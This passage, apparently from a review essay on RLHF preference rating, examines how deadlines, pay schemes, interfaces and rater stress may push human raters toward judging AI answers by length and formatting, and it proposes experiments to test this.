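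The task for people without the chatbot was the most similar to rating AI answers, because Zhi and colleagues also asked them to judge the documents. These people correctly judged the trustworthiness of 35% of the documents when they had 10 minutes and 44% when they had 30. They could summarise about two of the seven documents from memory after 10 minutes and three after 30. Documents they had not read counted as errors, so much of the drop in accuracy may be due to filtration. The researchers did not test whether hurried people trusted a document because it looked official.

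People who had the chatbot throughout remembered hardly more after 30 minutes than after 10, and while writing they looked back at the documents less than people who started without it. An aid that helps a hurried rater could therefore make an unhurried one read less. But writing an essay is a very different task from comparing two answers, because the writer needs to collect arguments and the rater needs to find faults.

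### Aids that add to the reading

A developer who can't give raters more time might try to make their work quicker. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested an interface designed to help people compare summaries of an article. Clicking a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, so raters could see where the texts overlapped. Six trained raters used the old interface for 500 articles and the new one for another 500.

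The raters took longer with the new screen and agreed less. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the task had also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best as they wanted. The raters had also used the old screen for six months. Over their last 100 judgments with the new one, agreement recovered to 0.52.

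All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect the raters praised it because they worked for the people asking. Most of the highlighted words were nouns. Highlighting nouns is a quick way to check whether a summary mentions a person or a place, but someone still has to read the sentence to know whether what it says about them is true.

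In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two aids for people judging answers to hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI system was right 75% of the time, and people knew it was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, half of them after reading AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a reliable difference. But those who read the arguments did better when the AI system was wrong.

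In the second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes per question to research the AI system's answer online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI system. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Research made people more confident in the AI system's answers, including the wrong ones.

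Twenty minutes per question was not enough to make people better judges than the system they were checking. Giving raters more time may help little if they use it to look for support for an answer they already believe. Showing them the arguments for the other answer seems more promising. A rater who compares two conflicting answers already sees the arguments for both.

Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Gooding and colleagues varied the time available. The aids also gave people more to read or do, which is a drawback when time is short. The best evidence for an aid under time pressure comes from Swaroop and colleagues, who looked separately at people who tended to follow bad advice. On hard puzzles, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first took longer, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. The result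 fits the earlier suggestion that raters check for errors before giving an overall score.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked people to compare AI answers under different time limits while also varying the answers' length, formatting or tone. The idea that time pressure makes raters rely more on these cues is therefore untested for AI answers.

The French government runs a website where people compare answers from two AI models. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the project, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. This worry is reasonable, but the project did not test it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied on length and the number of references, which is evidence about surface cues but not about time pressure.

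Existing results, even taken together, don't show how a time limit affects raters' preference for structured answers. In some experiments, people follow AI recommendations more under a time limit, and people like structured answers when they have no limit. But a hurried rater might notice the structure and have no time to benefit from it, or might choose the answer with headings because it is the only one they can skim.

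The missing experiment could be fairly small. In the opening section's example, a time limit raises the share of cases in which raters choose the longer of two equally good answers from 60% to 75%. About 150 independent judgments under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 65% would take about 1,500 per condition. If each rater judges many pairs, the judgments are not independent and researchers would need more of them. Even so, the total would be modest compared with the 19,600 comparisons that Singhal and colleagues analysed.

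Pairs of answers of equal quality would show whether length influences raters more under time pressure. To test whether length also starts to outweigh correctness, the researchers would need the two kinds of pairs described earlier, which distinguish noise from a shift in decision rule. They should also place some errors early in the answers and others late. If hurried raters miss mostly the late errors, they are running out of time to read. If they miss early and late errors equally often in well-formatted answers but catch both in plain ones, it is more likely that the formatting misleads them.

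## Records of rating work: times, limits and votes

Without an experiment that varies the time limit, the closest evidence comes from rating work. Workers and reporters have described how much time raters get, and researchers have studied how long people take to rate answers and how they vote.

### How long raters get

Most public information is about people who rate answers for Google through contractors. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described internal documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws, and raters did not need expertise in them. Stackhouse (2023), one of the raters, said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* that people often got two or three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to verify, and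 that software could lock slow raters out of paid work for days or weeks.

Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* describes preference comparisons in which raters saw a prompt and two answers and had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better one. Some said they were guessing because they had no time to research the answers.

Google disputed that software automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets. It told Alba that its suppliers, as the employers, determine hours and tasks. It also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that ratings don't directly affect what its models write. Ratings used to train a reward model affect a model's writing only indirectly, so Google's last statement doesn't rule out that kind of effect.

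The guidelines may matter as much as the time limit. They told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and said that judging helpfulness did not require a "rigorous fact check". One example in the guidelines treated the wrong year for a film, in an answer about Michael Jackson, as a minor error. A rater who gives correctness little weight may therefore be following instructions, and it's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the deadline or the guidelines were the reason.

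In the largest recent survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity questioned 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Of these, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group (at least a third of everyone surveyed) felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker on Google projects checked facts all day with five minutes per task. A former worker on the Outlier platform described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

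The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with complaints. The sample included content moderators and writers as well as raters. The survey is good evidence that tight limits exist, but it can't show how common they are in preference comparisons. Some rating work is slower. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who rates chatbot responses on Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks.

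Salomons (2026, *digital boss*) describes in a blog post his work as an AI trainer, which included reviewing AI output. He says that he had to rush although he is quick with a computer, and that the software passed a task to someone else if he took too long.

Some workers have apparently also saved effort by having AI do their work. OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models and has fired several for this, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Nothing links those cases to deadlines. But a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better can finish in seconds, and the vote then reflects what an AI judge favors, such as the bold text and emojis that Zhang and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo to strongly prefer.

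### Reading two answers against the clock

In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. At 240 words a minute, reading two answers of these lengths takes 88 seconds. Reading two answers of 400 words each takes 200 seconds. The table shows how much time remains for checking and deciding.

| Time allowed | Two answers, 352 words in total | Two answers, 800 words in total |
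|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 28 seconds short | 140 seconds short |
| 3 minutes | 92 seconds left | 20 seconds short |
| 5 minutes | 212 seconds left | 100 seconds left |
| 10 minutes | 512 seconds left | 400 seconds left |

With 60 seconds, a rater who starts with the longer of the two average answers finishes it in 48 seconds and reads 30% of the other. With three minutes, the rater can read both and check one claim, if looking up a claim takes a minute. Skilled raters can skim, but they leave out information when they do.

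An average time also makes a poor limit. Suppose half of the tasks take two minutes and the other half take eight. The average is five minutes, which is enough if raters can use the time they save on easy tasks for the hard ones. But if the software limits each task to five minutes, raters lose three of the eight minutes they need for each hard task. The limit then affects only the hard pairs, where a quick impression is least reliable.

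Pay can add to the pressure. A worker for Telus, another contractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that spending ten minutes on a five-minute task earns only five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, a typical wage there, that is $1.17 for ten minutes of work, or $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing, even after an hour of work.

An AI trainer writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, described a scheme that paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes, then about $14 an hour until the task timed out. If the higher rate lasts ten minutes, a worker earns about $6.50 for one 20-minute task but $8.33 for two ten-minute tasks. These workers face both a deadline and opportunity-cost time pressure.

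Raters can avoid a hard task by releasing it to someone else. More than 60% of workers in the survey did so at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so every week. Stackhouse says that releasing too many tasks could get a rater locked out. The hardest pairs may therefore go to the raters who are most willing to guess.

### Why fast votes differ from slow ones

Rating software can easily record how long each judgment takes, so researchers can compare whether an answer's length and formatting count for more in fast votes than in slow ones. But people who choose their own pace differ from people working under a time limit, and the comparison can mislead in at least three ways.

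Raters decide easy pairs quickly. Suppose a rater without a deadline follows the formula from the section on fitted rules, which gives quality a coefficient of 2 and surface appeal a coefficient of 1. When the better-formatted answer is also the better one, the rater picks it 95% of the time and takes 30 seconds. When the two attributes conflict, the rater picks the better-formatted answer only 27% of the time and takes a minute. The fast votes go to the better-formatted answer far more often than the slow ones do, even though the rater never hurries or changes rules.

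Careless raters are fast on everything. If one person takes 20 seconds per pair and picks the longer answer 70% of the time, and another takes two minutes and picks it 55% of the time, length again seems to matter more in fast votes. But the first rater might choose the same way even if made to wait two minutes.

The third problem can work in the opposite direction and hide a real effect of hurry. Long answers take longer to read, so the fast votes come mostly from pairs of short answers. Two short answers may differ by ten words, while two long ones differ by a hundred. If raters respond to the number of extra words, length will seem to matter less in the fast votes.

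Researchers can remove part of the problem by comparing each rater's votes only with that rater's other votes on pairs with similar word counts. Differences in difficulty remain, because preference datasets normally don't record how hard each choice was. Researchers can get better evidence when an employer changes the time limit. If one group's limit drops from five minutes to three, another group keeps the old limit, and the tasks, raters and guidelines stay the same, the change in votes is close to what an experiment would show.

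Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowdworkers rate 50 sets of chatbot responses for readability and coherence. They found that the time people took was related to how consistent the ratings were between raters. Because people set their own pace, the study can't show how a deadline would affect the ratings.

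Their main experiment shows why agreement is a poor check on hurried raters. Participants who first saw a reference response with a score of 100 gave ratings closer to 100 than those who did not, and they generally agreed more with each other. The shared starting point made them more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Similarly, if raters all started judging answers by their headings, they would agree more, and an employer who monitors agreement would conclude that the ratings had improved.

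Timing a single preference vote also doesn't show which part of the judgment took longest. If raters score each attribute separately, each score can be timed. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), three people with relevant education scored each answer to 300 questions on four aspects of presentation, including style and tone, and four of content, including accuracy and completeness. If raters took longer to score accuracy than style, that would show that accuracy takes more work to judge, but not that people neglect it when hurried.

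Ordinary answers can score better than others on content but worse on presentation. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on all four aspects of content but lost on most aspects of presentation. When the researchers described the criteria in GPT-4's prompt, its average score rose from 3.77 to 3.92 for accuracy and from 2.72 to 2.97 for completeness, but fell from 4.33 to 4.10 for style. A rater who has time only for presentation would tend to prefer the answers from the prompt without these descriptions, even though their content is worse. Pairs like these would suit the missing experiment well because nobody would have to add errors or padding.

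### Fast choices as strong preferences

Some researchers also use response times to estimate how strongly a rater prefers one answer over another, which a vote alone doesn't show. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore train a reward model on both the choice and its speed.

They sort the comparisons into groups in which speed should mean roughly the same thing, such as one group per rater, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. They then train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher in every pair, with the largest gap in the fastest comparison in each group.

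For two comparisons, let *s*₁ be the preferred answer's lead in the faster one and *s*₂ its lead in the slower one. Training makes the following probability as large as possible across the data:

P = e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + 1) × e^*s*₂ / (e^*s*₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, which always comes last. Including it pushes both leads above zero, so the model learns which answer won as well as how clearly. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

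Suppose a rater picks a well-formatted answer after 10 seconds and, in another pair, picks the more correct answer after checking for 90 seconds. If the reward model gives the formatted answer a lead of 1.7 and the correct one a lead of 0.5, P is 0.42. If it swaps the two leads, P is 0.17. Training therefore favours scores in which formatting counts for more than correctness. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the two probabilities of winning, so it gives 0.53 either way and favours neither set of scores.

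So if fast choices rest on surface cues, this method amplifies them. Grouping by rater doesn't help when the same person makes both kinds of choice. Kaufmann and colleagues recognise that rater speed and task complexity distort response times, and suggest also grouping by session or text complexity. That would deal with careless raters and long answers, but it can't separate someone who is quick because the better answer is obvious from one who is quick because they only looked at the formatting.

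In tests with response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. But a computer generated those times from the true strength of each preference, with added noise and differences in speed between groups, so faster choices were bound to indicate stronger preferences on average. The test on language models used agreement between raters instead of speed.

Evidence from simpler tasks supports the assumption that slower choices reflect weaker preferences. Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher found that people choosing between job candidates slowed down when the candidates' totals were close. But those choices took less than two seconds, with all the scores on screen. A rater may spend 88 seconds reading and two seconds deciding, so the total time mostly reflects how much they read. Under a tight limit, everyone may also finish just before the deadline, and the times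 then contain hardly any information about strength of preference.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which ranks AI models by the public's votes, offers a statistical correction for length and formatting known as style control. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for each AI model. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

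log-odds that A wins = *β*_A − *β*_B + *γ* × (difference in style)

Here *β* is a model's score after the correction, and *γ* measures how much a feature such as length affects the votes. Each feature, including lists, headings and bold text, has its own *γ*. The analysis can estimate these numbers because the same two AI models are compared many times. Sometimes one writes the longer answer and sometimes the other, and the *γ* for length measures how the chance of winning changes with length.

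The correction can change the ranking. Suppose model X typically writes 200 words and model Y 100, so the difference in length is a third of the total. X wins 55% of the votes, which gives it log-odds of 0.2. If *γ* is 0.9, length adds 0.3 to X's log-odds. Removing that puts X's score 0.1 below Y's, so Y would rank higher and win about 52.5% of the votes if both wrote answers of equal length.

But the size of *γ* isn't enough to determine why people prefer longer answers. In one scenario, every voter reads carefully and mildly prefers detail, with a *γ* of 0.9. In another, half of the voters ignore length, and the other half are in a hurry and have a *γ* of 1.8. With the corrected scores above, X wins 55.0% of the votes in the first scenario and 54.9% in the second. That difference is too small to detect with any realistic number of votes between these two models at these lengths.

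The correction can also remove too much. If voters choose the longer answer because it is more informative, *γ* includes part of that preference as a style effect, and a model that gives more complete answers loses some credit for them.

Style control also doesn't correct for errors that hurried voters miss. If voters skim an answer and overlook a wrong date, their votes don't reflect the error, and subtracting the effect of length doesn't change that. Even with a perfect estimate of *γ*, the corrected scores would still give models too little credit for being correct.

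### Stressed raters

Working conditions could also change what raters like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material leads raters to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and delay advice.

This is a hypothesis, as the paper presents no direct evidence that preference raters changed in this way. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material. The paper does explain why such a change would matter. If a fraction *f* of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by *δ*, that kind of answer's overall share of votes rises by *f* × *δ*. For example, if strained raters make 20% of judgments and strain raises the chance by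 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores that kind of answer 0.12 higher than the alternative.

Training can enlarge a small lead. In the idealised version of the method, the odds of writing one answer over another grow by a factor of e^(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The same calculation applies to any consistent shift, including a shift among hurried raters towards well-formatted answers.

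Adding raters would not remove the shift to simpler rules, and the conditions raters share would make it harder to measure. For instance, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters should more strongly prefer answers that validate the user the more distressing content they have seen, but testing this requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern finished AI models. For example, the warm style should appear mainly in answers to people in distress and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions. This pattern would be weak evidence about raters because, as the paper acknowledges, a company might deliberately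 train its model to comfort people in distress.

They also plan to audit preference data that includes timestamps and rater identities. An auditor would estimate how long each session lasted and how many recent prompts were distressing, then check whether choices drift during sessions or jump when a company changes its policy. If choices remained stable after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

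The same records could show whether length and formatting influence ratings more late in a session, though the effects of tiredness, practice and a rush to finish would be mixed together. The effects of stress and hurry would also be hard to separate. A sympathetic opening line takes a second to read, so a rater who favours an answer that has one may not have read any further.

### Preferences made up on the spot

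Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic question of whether raters have a preference before someone asks for one. They draw on research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and on Payne, Bettman and Johnson's work, in which people build a preference as they decide.

In two public datasets, some people rated similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person on similar material differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 such pairs did. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

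Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the person had rated the same exchange twice with clearly different results. They attributed 57% to the rater having no real preference and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to preference labels in general. The categories also depend partly on how the researchers read the content. If they judge that a greeting gives people no basis for a preference, they classify a changed rating of it as no real preference, whatever the rater was thinking.

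Only four of the 44 cases looked like mistakes in carrying out the task. In one, the chatbot had just repeated the user's words, and the same person rated the reply 47 the first time and 1 the second. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the person hadn't read it carefully the first time. Hurry could explain this error, but carelessness or boredom could explain it equally well.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. An employer who removes erratic raters may therefore shift the overall verdicts as well as reduce the noise. The remaining raters are not necessarily closer to the truth, since a person can be consistently too strict.

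Ghafouri and colleagues write that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they don't test this. Their method of comparing repeated ratings could test it. Raters would judge each pair of answers twice under a short time limit and twice under a long one, with enough time between repeats to forget their first choice. If they contradict themselves more often under the short limit but still tend to prefer the same answers as under the long one, the short limit has mostly added noise. If they reliably pick the correct answer under the long limit and just as reliably pick the well-formatted one under the short limit, they have changed how they judge. Checking consistency within each limit separately would not reveal this change.
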